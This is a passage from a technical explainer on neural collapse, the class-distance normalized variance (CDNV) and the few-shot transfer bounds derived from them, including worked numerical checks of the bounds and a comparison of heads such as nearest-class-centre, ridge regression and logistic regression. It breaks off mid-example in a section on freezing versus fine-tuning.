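The square root of the CDNV measures how far a typical image of class $i$ lies from its own class's average, as a fraction of the distance between the two class averages. During training, this fraction falls from a quarter to a tenth. The nearest-class-centre rule misclassifies an image only if it lies more than halfway to the other class's average.

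The last column shows why the measure has to be a ratio. Multiplying the features by ten makes the spread a hundred times larger but doesn't affect classification, since a head with weights ten times smaller gives the same scores. Similarly, a smaller spread alone doesn't show that the classes are better separated, because the distances between the averages may have shrunk in proportion. Dividing the spread by the squared distance between the averages removes the effect of scale.

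Papers define CDNV differently. Galanti and colleagues used the average of the two classes' spreads in 2021 and only the spread of class $i$ in 2022, but the two versions give the same result after averaging over all ordered pairs of classes. Luthra and colleagues add the two spreads, so a CDNV of 0.1 in their paper corresponds to 0.05 in the others. They also use a directional CDNV, which counts only the spread along the line joining the two class averages and matters for how many labelled examples a new task needs.

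### How complete the collapse is in practice

Real networks approach collapse without reaching it. Zhao and colleagues point out that measures of collapse level off at small positive values because training stops after a finite time and the step size shrinks. They compare each network's values with those at the start of its training and with the lowest values in any run, because no agreed threshold separates collapsed networks from uncollapsed ones.

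The choice of optimiser affects which properties of neural collapse appear. Adam and AdamW differ only in how they apply weight decay. Adam adds it to the error signal before rescaling the update for each weight, while AdamW applies it separately. In one comparison on photographs of clothing, the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, fell by 99.5% with Adam and 97.2% with AdamW. The mismatch between the head's weights and the class averages fell by 79.5% with Adam but only 45.2% with AdamW. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse, which is correct if neural collapse requires the full set of properties. This matters less for feature reuse, because the user discards the old head and the clusters were tight with both optimisers.

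Training images cluster more tightly than new images of the same classes. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) confirmed neural collapse on the training set but did not find it on the test images in their experiment with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. This is a problem for any explanation of transfer that relies on exact collapse, because a target task's images all come from outside the source training set and belong to new classes. The theory of Galanti and colleagues (2022) requires only that the clusters be tight enough.

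A longer terminal phase, the training after the first epoch with no training errors, does not always improve the source classifier. In Papyan and colleagues' results, test accuracy rose during this phase in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three falls were on ImageNet, the usual source task, where one network dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%. Tight feature clusters can also harm reuse by erasing differences within a class that a later task needs.

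Collapse is strongest at the end of the network, where the reused features come from. Súkeník and colleagues' argument extends to any fixed number of final layers, but not to a fixed fraction of the layers in a very deep network. Luthra and colleagues cite experiments in which clustering by class grew stronger from layer to layer even when pretraining used no labels.

### More classes than the features have room for

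A simplex of $l$ points needs $l - 1$ dimensions, so $p$ features have room for one only if $l$ is at most $p + 1$. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which is enough for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied the case of more than $p + 1$ classes, with features and head weights of fixed length. They narrowed a network to 10 features, where at most 11 points can be equally far apart, and trained it on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The features of each class's images still gathered at their average. The averages approached an arrangement that Jiang and colleagues call a softmax code, which places points on a sphere to maximize the smallest distance between any point and the region spanned by the others.

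In a simplex, the average for "cat" is as far from the average for "dog" as from the average for "truck", so the distances don't show which classes are alike. In a softmax code, some pairs have to be closer than others, and the networks tended to put similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. When Jiang and colleagues forced a different assignment of classes to positions, the networks performed worse.

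Language models are an extreme case. Predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a classification task with tens of thousands of classes of very unequal size. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small language models, each with 64 to 1,024 features, on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. More than half of the sequences began with "Once upon a time", and a comma came next in only three-quarters of those. The same input therefore belongs to several classes, which no feature map can separate. Súkeník and colleagues exclude language pretraining from their theorem for this reason.

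Wu and Papyan still found partial collapse in their language models. Wider models and longer training gave tighter clusters and more evenly spread cluster averages, though the head's weights did not align with those averages. Models with tighter clusters also tended to predict new text better, but larger models have both tighter clusters and better predictions. To remove the effect of size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training data. Among these copies, differences in clustering accounted for about 19% of the variation in the loss on new text.

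## Why would that structure extend to classes never seen in training?

Neural collapse concerns the training images of the source classes, but a target task consists of new images of new classes. Galanti, György and Hutter connect the two by assuming that each class is a random draw from a large population of classes. The source task contains $l$ draws from this population, and the target task contains $k$ further draws.

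In this framework, a class is a probability distribution over inputs. The class "teapot" assigns a probability to each teapot photograph that people might take, and the $m$ training images are a sample from that distribution. The pretraining data therefore come from sampling classes, then sampling images within each class.

A classifier trained on enough images, and not flexible enough to memorise them, also does well on new images of the same kind. Galanti and colleagues apply the same reasoning to classes, treating each class as one example. If a feature map of limited flexibility turns 1,000 randomly drawn classes into tight, well-separated clusters, it will probably do the same to the next class drawn.

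### From training images to new classes

The first step is to extend the result from the training images to new images of the same classes. The average and spread of the features $f$ produces for $m$ teapot photographs, say 1,000, are close to those for all teapot photographs, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. However, training adjusted $f$ to these images, so the clusters are tighter on them than on new ones. The proof allows for this by bounding the error for every network that training could have produced, and the bound is looser when those networks are more flexible.

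The average CDNV (spread divided by squared distance) over pairs of source classes estimates the expected CDNV of a random pair of new classes. With $l$ source classes, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt l$. Training has adjusted $f$ to these particular classes, so the estimate needs the same allowance here. The pairs also aren't independent, because they share classes. Sixty classes form 3,540 ordered pairs, but each class belongs to 118 of them, so there are only 60 independent draws. Galanti and colleagues handle this with a 2019 result by Maurer and Pontil, which covers averages whose terms depend on one another.

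Training on more images per class can't replace training on more classes. Galanti (2026), in *Why Pretrained Classifiers Work So Well in Few-Shot Learning*, gives the extreme case where all the images in each class are duplicates. Raising $m$, the number of images per class, would then add no information about any other class.

It remains to show that a small CDNV means few errors. Suppose the nearest-class-centre rule knows the exact averages of classes $i$ and $j$, which lie a distance $d$ apart. It can mistake an image of class $i$ for class $j$ only if the image's features lie at least $d/2$ from $\mu_i$. The squared distance from $\mu_i$ is $v_i$ on average, and a quantity that is never negative can reach $t$ times its average with probability at most $1/t$. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most

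$$\frac{v_i}{(d/2)^2} = 4V_{ij}.$$

A CDNV of 0.01 thus guarantees an error of at most 4% between two classes. The guarantee is weaker when the rule has to estimate the averages from a few examples. For $k$ classes with $n$ labelled examples each, Galanti and colleagues proved in 2021 that the error is at most $16(k-1)(1 + 1/n)$ times the CDNV. With five classes, five examples of each and a CDNV of 0.01, this bound is 77%, only slightly below the 80% error of random guessing.

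### The flaw in the 2021 proof

Galanti and colleagues presented this version at ICLR in 2022. Later that year, a workshop paper by Galanti, György and Hutter, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transfer Learning via Neural Collapse*, described several of the ICLR version's assumptions as unrealistic. As their longer 2022 paper explains, the main problem is that the expected CDNV of new classes can be huge even when the transfer error is small.

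Suppose nearly all pairs of classes have a spread of 0.25 and class averages 5 apart, which gives a CDNV of 0.01. One pair in a thousand, perhaps two nearly identical species of moss, has the same spread but class averages only 0.001 apart. Its CDNV is 0.25/0.000001, or 250,000, which raises the average over all pairs from 0.01 to about 250. Yet even if the nearest-class-centre rule misclassified every image of the two mosses, that pair would add at most 0.001 to the average error over pairs.

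If the population contains infinitely many classes and the features have limited length, some class averages must lie arbitrarily close together. Galanti and colleagues conclude that the expected CDNV is then infinite. It can be, but very close pairs may also be rare enough to keep it finite.

The 2021 proof avoided the problem by assuming a minimum distance between any two population class averages under every feature map that training might produce. The bound grows as this minimum distance shrinks. If even one candidate map sends all inputs to the same point, the minimum distance is zero and the bound fails for every map.

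### Counting near-misses instead

The repaired proof drops the expected CDNV of new classes and bounds the errors of the nearest-class-centre rule directly. It appeared online in 2022, and Galanti lists it as published in JMLR in 2026.

For an image $x$ of class $i$ and a competing class $j$, let

$$r = \|f(x) - \hat\mu_i\| - \|f(x) - \hat\mu_j\|,$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\mu_j$ are the centres estimated from $n$ examples each. The rule makes a mistake when $r$ is positive. Galanti and colleagues replace this yes-or-no count with a soft-margin loss, which depends on a margin $\Delta$:

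$$\ell_\Delta(r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r < -\Delta \\ 1 + r/\Delta & \text{if } -\Delta \le r \le 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } r > 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the margin is 0.1 and an image is at distance 1.00 from its own class's centre and 1.05 from the other, so $r = -0.05$. The rule classifies the image correctly, but the loss is 0.5 because the image is closer to its own centre by only half the margin.

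The loss never exceeds 1, so the two mosses can no longer dominate the average. It is also never smaller than the yes-or-no count, so an upper bound on the loss is also an upper bound on the error. If the features shift by a small amount, the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount divided by $\Delta$. The statistical tools for generalizing from a sample to a population require this gradual change, which the yes-or-no count lacks because it jumps from 0 to 1.

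The proof then runs as follows.

1. If the rule misclassifies an image, at least one of the $k-1$ wrong centres is as close as the right one. The transfer error is therefore at most $k-1$ times the expected error on a random pair of new classes.
2. The soft-margin loss on a random pair of new classes is at most the average over pairs of source classes, plus a term that shrinks with $l$. The margin doubles, from $\Delta$ to $2\Delta$.
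3. The loss on a pair of source classes is at most about four times the loss on their training images, plus a term that shrinks with $m$. The margin doubles again, to $4\Delta$.
4. On the training images, the average loss is at most $12 + 212/n$ times the average CDNV, as long as the margin is no more than a tenth of the distance between the two class averages.

To satisfy the last condition for all pairs, Galanti and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 0.025 times the smallest distance between any two source-class averages, so that $4\Delta$ is a tenth of that distance. The proof still requires a gap between averages, but only among the source classes and only for the network that training produced. Anyone with the network and its training data can measure this gap.

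### The theorem, term by term

Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor that grows with the square root of the network's depth, the result is

$$L_{\mathcal D}(f) \;\lesssim\; (k-1)\,\overline{V} \;+\; (k-1)\,\frac{C(f)\,B}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{n^2}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt l}\right).$$

The guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of source classes and images, and for all feature maps of the given design at once, so it covers whichever one training finds.

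| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $k-1$ | The number of wrong centres that could attract an image |
| $\overline V$ | The average CDNV over ordered pairs of source classes, measured on the training images |
| $C(f)$ | The network norm: for each layer, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, multiplied over all layers |
| $B$ | The length of the longest possible input vector |
| $\Lambda$ | The smallest distance between two source-class averages |
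| $n^2/\sqrt m$ | The cost of going from training images to new images of the same classes |
| $1/\sqrt l$ | The cost of going from source classes to new classes |

The ratio $C(f)B/\Lambda$ compares how much the network could stretch its inputs with how far apart it places the classes. No feature vector can be longer than $C(f)B$. Multiplying all the features by ten raises $C(f)$ and $\Lambda$ by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the features.

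This ratio has to separate real structure from memorisation. Suppose someone shuffles the source labels at random. A large enough network can still drive the CDNV on its training images to zero by memorising each image's label. But every "class", including any new one drawn the same way, is now a sample of the same mixture of images, so the transfer error when $k$ is 5 is 80%, the same as guessing. The theorem still holds, so its remaining terms must add up to at least 0.8 for this network. A small source CDNV is therefore not enough, and the theorem guarantees transfer only if $C(f)B/\Lambda$ is also small.

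The factor $n^2$ makes the bound worse as the number of labelled examples grows. Galanti and colleagues think this is probably an artefact of their proof, and a minor one, since they care about $n$ below about 10. They also prove two refinements.

One refinement replaces most of the CDNV term with the share of training images that lie within a margin of being misclassified. For example, suppose the features of two classes lie on circles of radius 1 around averages that are 4 apart. The CDNV is 1/16, but no image is close to being misclassified, because each is at distance 1 from its own class average and at least 3 from the other. The other refinement shrinks the CDNV term when the features spread equally in all directions around each average.

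The theorem covers plain networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and sets negative results to zero. The networks in Galanti and colleagues' experiments also rescale their features between layers, and most have the shortcut connections of a residual network, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

### What the bound comes to in numbers

The full statement includes the constants, so it is possible to check how large the bound is. The step from source classes to new classes costs mainly

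$$(k-1)\,\frac{C(f)B}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{355}{\sqrt l}\,\sqrt{\log l\,\big(q \log 2 + \log p\big)},$$

where $q$ is the depth of the network and the logarithms are natural. Take sizes like those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet: depth 50, 2,048 features and 1,000 source classes, with five target classes. Let $C(f)B/\Delta$ equal 1. The last square root is then 17.1, and the term is $4 \times 355 \times 17.1/31.6$, or about 770. An error can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless at this size. The table gives the same term for other numbers of source classes.

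| Source classes $l$ | 60 | 1,000 | 1 million | 220 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-count term | 2,400 | 770 | 34 | 0.1 |

Even these figures are too low, because the ratio can't be as low as 1 in the theorem. All 1,000 class averages lie within a distance $C(f)B$ of the origin, so the smallest gap between them is at most about 1.41 times that distance. With $\Delta$ at 0.025 times the smallest gap, the ratio is at least 28, which raises the term for 1,000 classes to about 22,000. The term for going from training images to new images is at least 160,000 for 1,281 images per class and $n = 5$.

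Real networks would have a far higher ratio, because $C(f)$ multiplies the norms of all the layers. A layer that passes 100 numbers on unchanged has a norm of 10, the square root of 100. For fifty such layers, the product of the norms is $10^{50}$, although together they leave the input unchanged.

The CDNV term is also hard to make small. For $k = n = 5$ and 1,281 images per class, the coefficient on the average source CDNV is about 870, so that average must be below 0.0009 for this term alone to fall under 80%, the error rate of guessing.

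In their abstract, Galanti and colleagues describe their theorem as the first transfer bound that is "non-vacuous in the few-shot setting". The claim makes sense as a statement about a limit. They say earlier theories of learning from several tasks require a sequence of source tasks and enough labelled target examples to fit a classifier. Their own bound goes to zero with $n$ fixed at 1 or 5 if $l$ and $m$ grow, the source CDNV goes to zero and $C(f)B/\Lambda$ doesn't grow too fast. The theorem therefore shows that one broad classification task can, in principle, make the few-shot error arbitrarily small. It doesn't predict the accuracy of any particular network. Galanti and colleagues call their bounds "typically loose" and offer them as a proof of concept.

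### Guarantees with usable numbers

More recent work uses "non-vacuous" more strictly, for a guarantee that a particular classifier's error is below 100%. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, obtained such guarantees from 100 labelled examples. They started from CLIP-ViT-B/32, an image network with about 88 million weights, and seven versions of it, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. For an eighth dataset, they averaged the weights of the seven networks and learned only the mixing proportions.

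Their guarantee comes from a family of results known as PAC-Bayes bounds. Let $N$ be the number of labelled examples in all, $\hat L$ the error on them and $\delta$ the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong. The simplest version is

$$L \;\le\; \hat L + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \log (N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}}.$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far learning has moved the mixing proportions from a distribution chosen beforehand. It can be small because there are few proportions to learn, and the size of the networks does not appear in the formula. Even if the proportions don't move, a guarantee from 100 examples with a 5% chance of failing adds about 20 percentage points to the error, so it is rough.

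The table shows the results of a version that mixes the networks layer by layer. It uses half of the 100 examples to choose the starting proportions and the other half to adjust them and compute the guarantee.

| Target dataset | Error on test images (%) | Guaranteed maximum error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 11.7 | 30.9 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 33.3 | 48.3 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 30.9 | 59.4 |
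| DTD, textures | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 54.9 | 86.1 |

When Kim and colleagues learned the same mixing proportions only to fit the examples, the error on MNIST was slightly lower, at 11.3%, but the guarantee was vacuous. Their main results cover only the five of eight datasets on which merging worked. The guarantees also apply to a classifier that draws slightly different mixing proportions for each input, and a version for a single fixed network gave looser guarantees. The method extends to language models. With 100 examples per task, the guaranteed maximum error of the merged Mistral-7B model ranged from 36% to 92% over 15 tasks.

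*Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, a 2026 ICML paper, limits the choice in another way. Its method trains a generator on earlier tasks to produce small sets of weight adjustments, samples a finite number of them for a new task, and keeps the one that best fits the labelled examples. Because the number of candidates is finite, the margin added to the error measured on those examples grows only with the logarithm of that number. By a standard bound with a 5% risk of failure, picking the best of 1,000 candidates with 100 examples adds about 22 percentage points, compared with about 12 for testing a single candidate.

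*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026) reported tight generalisation guarantees for language models adapted to judge whether text is safe. Their tightness depended more on the complexity of the adaptation than on the size of the model.

All three methods certify one classifier for one task, using labelled examples of that task. They can't predict during pretraining how well a network will do on tasks that nobody has described yet. Galanti and colleagues address that question.

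Other researchers predict few-shot error from the geometry of the target classes. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues fit a Gaussian model to the pretrained features to predict the error on new data without a validation set. Luthra and colleagues derive bounds from directional CDNV that closely follow the measured few-shot error of self-supervised networks. Both methods start from the target classes, so neither needs assumptions about how those classes relate to the source classes.

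### One population of classes

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the training and target classes come from the same population. Galanti stresses that this assumption is modest in that training doesn't require knowing the population, and the population doesn't need to have any particular mathematical form. However, the theorem doesn't apply if the target classes come from a different population.

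The assumption also rules out the example of five teapot makers, in which a feature map puts all teapots at the same point. If the population contains classes as narrow as "teapots by this maker", a large random source task will contain such classes too, and a feature map that merges all teapots would do badly on it. But in practice people choose the source classes, usually at one level of detail, and later users may want finer classes.

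The target classes must also be independent of one another. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 120 are breeds of dog, so a random set of five is all dogs about once in 40,000 draws. A feature map could therefore fail on every all-dog task and still have a transfer error close to zero. But users often want to tell apart closely related things, such as five breeds of dog or five models of car.

CIFAR-FS meets the assumption almost by construction because it splits classes at random, while FC-100, which splits them by broad category, does not. Galanti and colleagues found 5-shot accuracy of 82.9% on CIFAR-FS and 56.9% on FC-100, a gap similar to the one Tian and colleagues found. Part of the gap probably arises because the target classes in FC-100 are more similar to one another.

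### Experiments with 5 to 60 source classes

Since the bound can't predict accuracy, the evidence for the explanation has to come from experiments. Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 randomly chosen source classes from mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS, FC-100 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters. EMNIST has too few source classes (35) for the larger numbers. They used wide residual networks and similar networks without shortcut connections, and averaged the results over 20 random starting points. During training they measured the CDNV on the source training images, on new images of the source classes and on the target classes. They also measured the 5-shot accuracy of a ridge regression head on random 5-way tasks.

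The CDNV on the source classes fell during training, on both the training images and new ones. Networks trained on more source classes had a higher CDNV on those classes, because separating more classes is harder, but they had a lower CDNV and higher 5-shot accuracy on the target classes.

The reversal shows that source CDNV alone is a poor guide to transfer, since the networks with the tightest source clusters had the least useful features. In the theorem, the class-count term has to account for the better transfer. That term falls by a factor of about 2.2 between 5 and 60 source classes if the norm ratio and margin stay the same. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of classes itself is responsible, because each added class also brought more training images.

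Timing within a single run gives separate evidence. With 64 source classes and a learning rate that dropped in stages, few-shot accuracy peaked at around 16,000 training steps on CIFAR-FS and 20,000 on mini-ImageNet. The CDNV on the target classes was near its minimum at those points. Afterwards, the CDNV rose slightly and accuracy fell slightly as the networks began to overfit to the source classes. The smallest distance between class averages grew during training and, for target classes, with the number of source classes, as the theory requires.

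These results are correlations. Goldblum and colleagues (2020), whom Galanti and colleagues also cite, came closer to testing cause and effect. They changed the training procedure to directly encourage tighter clusters, and few-shot accuracy improved.

But the clusters of new classes were far from tight. The CDNV on the target classes levelled off above 1 and stayed well above the source values on every dataset except EMNIST. A CDNV above 1 means that a typical image is farther from its own class average than the two class averages are from each other. The error guarantee of $4V_{ij}$ is then at least 400%, yet the networks were reasonably accurate. Galanti and colleagues attribute the high CDNV to the small number of source classes.

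New classes can be easy to tell apart without collapsing to tight clusters, probably because the CDNV counts spread in all directions, and most of that spread may not matter for classification. The wide residual networks had 256 features. If two classes have the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread, equal in all 256 directions, and a CDNV of 1, the standard deviation along the line joining their averages is only a sixteenth of the distance between them. An image would have to lie eight standard deviations from its class average along that line to cross the halfway point, which practically never happens. Galanti and colleagues prove an error bound for this Gaussian case that shrinks exponentially as the CDNV falls. Real features don't spread so evenly, so the example only illustrates how new classes can stay separable.

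## How many labelled examples does a new task need?

New classes can be easy to tell apart even when their clusters are loose, if the user knows the class averages. In practice the user has to estimate these averages from $n$ labelled examples per class. With $k$ classes, an image is misclassified if any of the $k-1$ wrong averages is closer to it than the right one.

### Errors in the estimated centres

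The average feature vector of $n$ independent examples from class $c$ has an expected squared distance of $v_c/n$ from the true class average $\mu_c$, where $v_c$ is the spread of the class. For a spread of 0.25, the typical distance is 0.5 with one example, 0.22 with five and 0.05 with 100.

An error of 0.5 in the estimated centre of a class usually does little harm, even if another class lies at distance 1 and the error is as long as the distance to the halfway point. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random displacement points almost at right angles to the line between the two classes, so it barely moves the centre towards the other class.

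Sideways errors still matter when the classes have different spreads. For an image $x$ of class $i$, let

$$M = \|f(x) - \hat\mu_j\|^2 - \|f(x) - \hat\mu_i\|^2$$

be the margin by which the right centre beats the centre of class $j$. Luthra and colleagues calculate its average as

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = d_{ij}^2 + \frac{v_j - v_i}{n},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the true averages. A sideways error on average puts a centre further from every image, so a class with a noisy centre loses images to a class with a more accurate one. Take two averages at distance 1, a compact class with spread 0.25 and a diffuse class with spread 1. With one example each, the average margin is 1.75 for images of the compact class and only 0.25 for images of the diffuse class. With five examples each, the margins are 1.15 and 0.85.

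### More classes, more wrong centres

In 2021, Galanti and colleagues proved the bound $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$, where $V$ is the average CDNV over pairs of target classes.

The factor $k-1$ comes from adding up the chances that an image is closer to each wrong centre than to the right one. If each pair of classes has an error of 1%, the total error is at most 4% for five classes and 99% for a hundred. The sum overstates the error because an unusual image is often closer to several wrong centres at once, and the sum counts it once for each. In Dhillon and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-21k, $k-1$ grew 40-fold between 5 and 160 classes, but the error grew only about fivefold with one example per class and ninefold with five.

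The factor $1+1/n$ is 2 for one example, 1.2 for five and never less than 1. The bound can therefore fall by at most half, however many examples the user collects. Measured errors can fall faster. In the same 5-way tests, going from one example to five cut the error by a factor of three. The bound cannot fall further because it includes the whole spread of each class, which remains even when the user knows the class centres exactly. The 2022 proof by Galanti and colleagues has the same weakness. Its coefficient on the CDNV falls from 224 for one example to 54 for five, but never drops below 12.

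### Spread along the line between two classes

Suppose the user knows both centres. Let $X$ be how far an image of class $i$ lies from $\mu_i$ in the direction of $\mu_j$. The nearest-class-centre rule picks the wrong class exactly when $X$ exceeds $d_{ij}/2$. Movement perpendicular to that direction changes both squared distances equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti therefore proposed the directional CDNV in 2025:

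$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{\text{average of } X^2}{d_{ij}^2}.$$

The directional CDNV replaces the total spread $v_i$ in the ordinary CDNV with the spread along one line. If a class spreads equally in all $p$ directions, its directional CDNV is $1/p$ of its ordinary CDNV.

With known centres, the error between two classes is at most $4\tilde V_{ij}$. Luthra and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality to prove that no number smaller than 4 works for every distribution. Suppose the two class averages are at distance 1 and $\tilde V_{ij}$ is 0.01, so the guarantee is 4%. One image in 26 lies at the halfway point, $X = 0.5$, and all the others lie at $X = -0.02$. The average of $X$ is then zero and the average of $X^2$ is 0.01. The rule can misclassify every image at the halfway point, or 3.8% of all images. As $\tilde V_{ij}$ shrinks, the worst-case error gets proportionally closer to $4\tilde V_{ij}$.

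Few real classes have this shape. If $X$ followed a bell curve with the same spread, the halfway point would lie five standard deviations away, and the error would be about one in 3.5 million. A better constant therefore requires an assumption about how often extreme images occur.

### The bound for $n$ examples

Luthra and colleagues (March 2026) extend this result to centres estimated from $n$ examples. Write $U_{ij} = V_{ij} + V_{ji}$ for the ordinary CDNV counted in both directions. For $n \ge 10$, their Theorem 4.1 bounds the average error of the nearest-class-centre rule by

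$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{4\tilde V_{ij} + \big(\sqrt{E_1} + \sqrt{E_2} + \sqrt{E_3}\big)^2}{\Big(1 + \frac{v_j - v_i}{n\,d_{ij}^2}\Big)^2}.$$

| Term | Value for a pair of classes | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| $4\tilde V_{ij}$ | does not depend on $n$ | The image's own position along the line |
| $E_1$ | $(4U_{ij}^2 + U_{ij})/n$ | The image's position relative to the midpoint, combined with errors in the centres |
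| $E_2$ | $U_{ij}/n$ | Errors in the centres along the line |
| $E_3$ | $(\Theta_{ij} + 2(n-1)U_{ij}^2)/n^3$ | A difference in length between the two centres' errors |

The quantity $\Theta_{ij}$ is the average fourth power of an image's distance from its class average, summed over both classes and divided by $d_{ij}^4$. It is large when a class has a few images very far from its average.

The proof splits the margin $M$ into $d_{ij}^2$, a part that depends on $X$, and parts that depend on the errors in the centres. The new image is independent of the labelled examples, so the variance of the $X$ part and the variance of the rest add. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with a positive average falls to zero or below with probability at most its variance divided by its squared average. The $X$ part has variance $4d_{ij}^4\tilde V_{ij}$, and dividing this by $d_{ij}^4$ gives the leading term.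 The denominator in the theorem corrects for classes with different spreads.

Take two classes at distance 1, each with a spread of 0.25 shared evenly over 512 features with bell-shaped variation. Then $V_{ij} = 0.25$, $U_{ij} = 0.5$, $\Theta_{ij} \approx 0.125$ and $\tilde V_{ij} = 0.25/512 \approx 0.0005$. For $n = 10$,

$$E_1 = \frac{1 + 0.5}{10} = 0.15, \quad E_2 = \frac{0.5}{10} = 0.05, \quad E_3 = \frac{0.125 + 4.5}{1000} \approx 0.0046.$$

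The square roots are 0.387, 0.224 and 0.068, which sum to 0.679. Squaring the sum gives 0.461, and adding $4\tilde V_{ij} \approx 0.002$ gives a guaranteed maximum error of 46%. For $n = 100$, the roots are 0.122, 0.071 and 0.007, and the same steps give 4.2%. Guessing between two classes has an error of 50%.

The table compares this with earlier bounds for the same two classes.

| Guaranteed maximum error (%) | $n$ = 10 | $n$ = 100 | $n$ = 1,000 |
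|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 bound, any features | 440 | 404 | 400 |
| 2021 bound, equal spread in all directions | 41 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 2025 directional bound | 326 | 99 | 31 |
| 2026 directional bound | 46 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The general 2021 bound is useless here at any $n$. The same paper has a version for features that spread equally in all directions, which replaces the factor $1 + 1/n$ with $1/p + 1/n$ and does about as well as the new theorem. The new theorem doesn't need this symmetry, which real features lack. It improves on the 2025 bound because its error term for estimating the centres falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

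All of these figures are far above the true error. With one example per class, the margin $M$ for the bell-shaped features in the example has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the rule almost never makes a mistake. The figures are so high because the proof also covers the case where all of a class's spread lies in one direction, which is when errors in the centres matter most. In the example, the spread is even over 512 directions.

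The error in estimating the centres also limits the theorem's usefulness at the sample sizes that few-shot benchmarks use. Luthra and colleagues prove a looser version that holds from $n = 1$, but for this example with $n = 5$ it gives a bound of 125%. The bound grows with more classes. With five such classes, all at distance 1 from one another, it is 185% for $n = 10$ and 17% for $n = 100$.

Luthra and colleagues compared the theorem with measured errors on frozen networks, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, none of which had trained on class labels. They drew random pairs of mini-ImageNet classes, estimated each class's centre from $n$ images and measured the error on test images. The theorem's bound fell below 50% at moderate $n$ and followed the measured error closely, while the 2025 bound stayed above 50%. Two-class tasks are the easiest case for the theorem, since $k - 1$ is 1. The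 networks trained on images alone had also already seen the mini-ImageNet images, because they had pretrained on ImageNet, which contains them.

### Choosing a head as $n$ grows

The nearest-class-centre rule uses only the class averages. This helps when $n$ is small, because averages are the easiest thing to estimate, but hurts when $n$ is large, because the rule ignores the shape of the clusters.

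In an example with two features and two classes, the class averages are 1 apart along the horizontal axis. Each class has a bell-shaped spread, with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the rising diagonal and 0.05 along the falling one. The nearest-class-centre rule misclassifies about 8% of images even with the exact centres. A linear head that scores images by their position along the falling diagonal makes almost no mistakes.

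Finding that better direction requires knowing how examples vary within each class. With one example per class, the labelled images give no information about this variation. With $k = 5$ classes and $n = 5$ examples of each, the examples deviate from their class averages in at most $k(n-1) = 20$ directions, out of the 2,048 in a ResNet-50's feature space. With 100 classes and 500 examples of each, there are enough deviations to cover all 2,048.

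Ridge regression lies between these extremes. When its penalty $\lambda$ is very large, the weights reduce to $F^\top Y/\lambda$, so the column for each class is proportional to the sum of that class's labelled feature vectors and points in the same direction as the estimated centre. When $\lambda$ is small, the head fits the labelled examples closely and takes account of the spread. Galanti and colleagues let $\lambda$ grow in proportion to $\sqrt{kn}$, while the entries of $F^\top F$ grow roughly in proportion to $kn$, so their head relies less on the class averages as examples accumulate.

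Logistic regression does well even with very few labelled examples. In Tian and colleagues' 1-shot test, it beat the nearest-neighbour rule by 2.4 points. With one example per class, each class centre is that example, so logistic regression also beat the nearest-centre rule by 2.4 points. Galanti and colleagues rank ridge regression between logistic regression and the centre rule, but they compare results from different networks.

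A fitted head needs regularization when examples are few. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) fitted linear probes to CoCa, a network pretrained on images with captions, and describes them as prone to overfitting. Its experiments used a separate search for the weight decay, dropout and other settings at each number of examples per class. The search relied on validation images, which are scarce in few-shot tasks. Adding altered copies of the labelled images raised accuracy with one example per class, raised it less with three, and lowered it with five.

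Heads with more adjustable weights need even more data. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025), a linear probe beat a larger trained head when there were few training images from Sun397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. The gap narrowed as the number of training images grew.

### Freezing or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts the most weights, since it changes $f$ itself. Kumar and colleagues found that it can also damage good features, and they use a linear model to explain how.

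As a small example, suppose the input is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining has found a perfect feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the head multiplies it by a weight $w$, which starts at 0. In every labelled example, $x_2$ happens to be 0.

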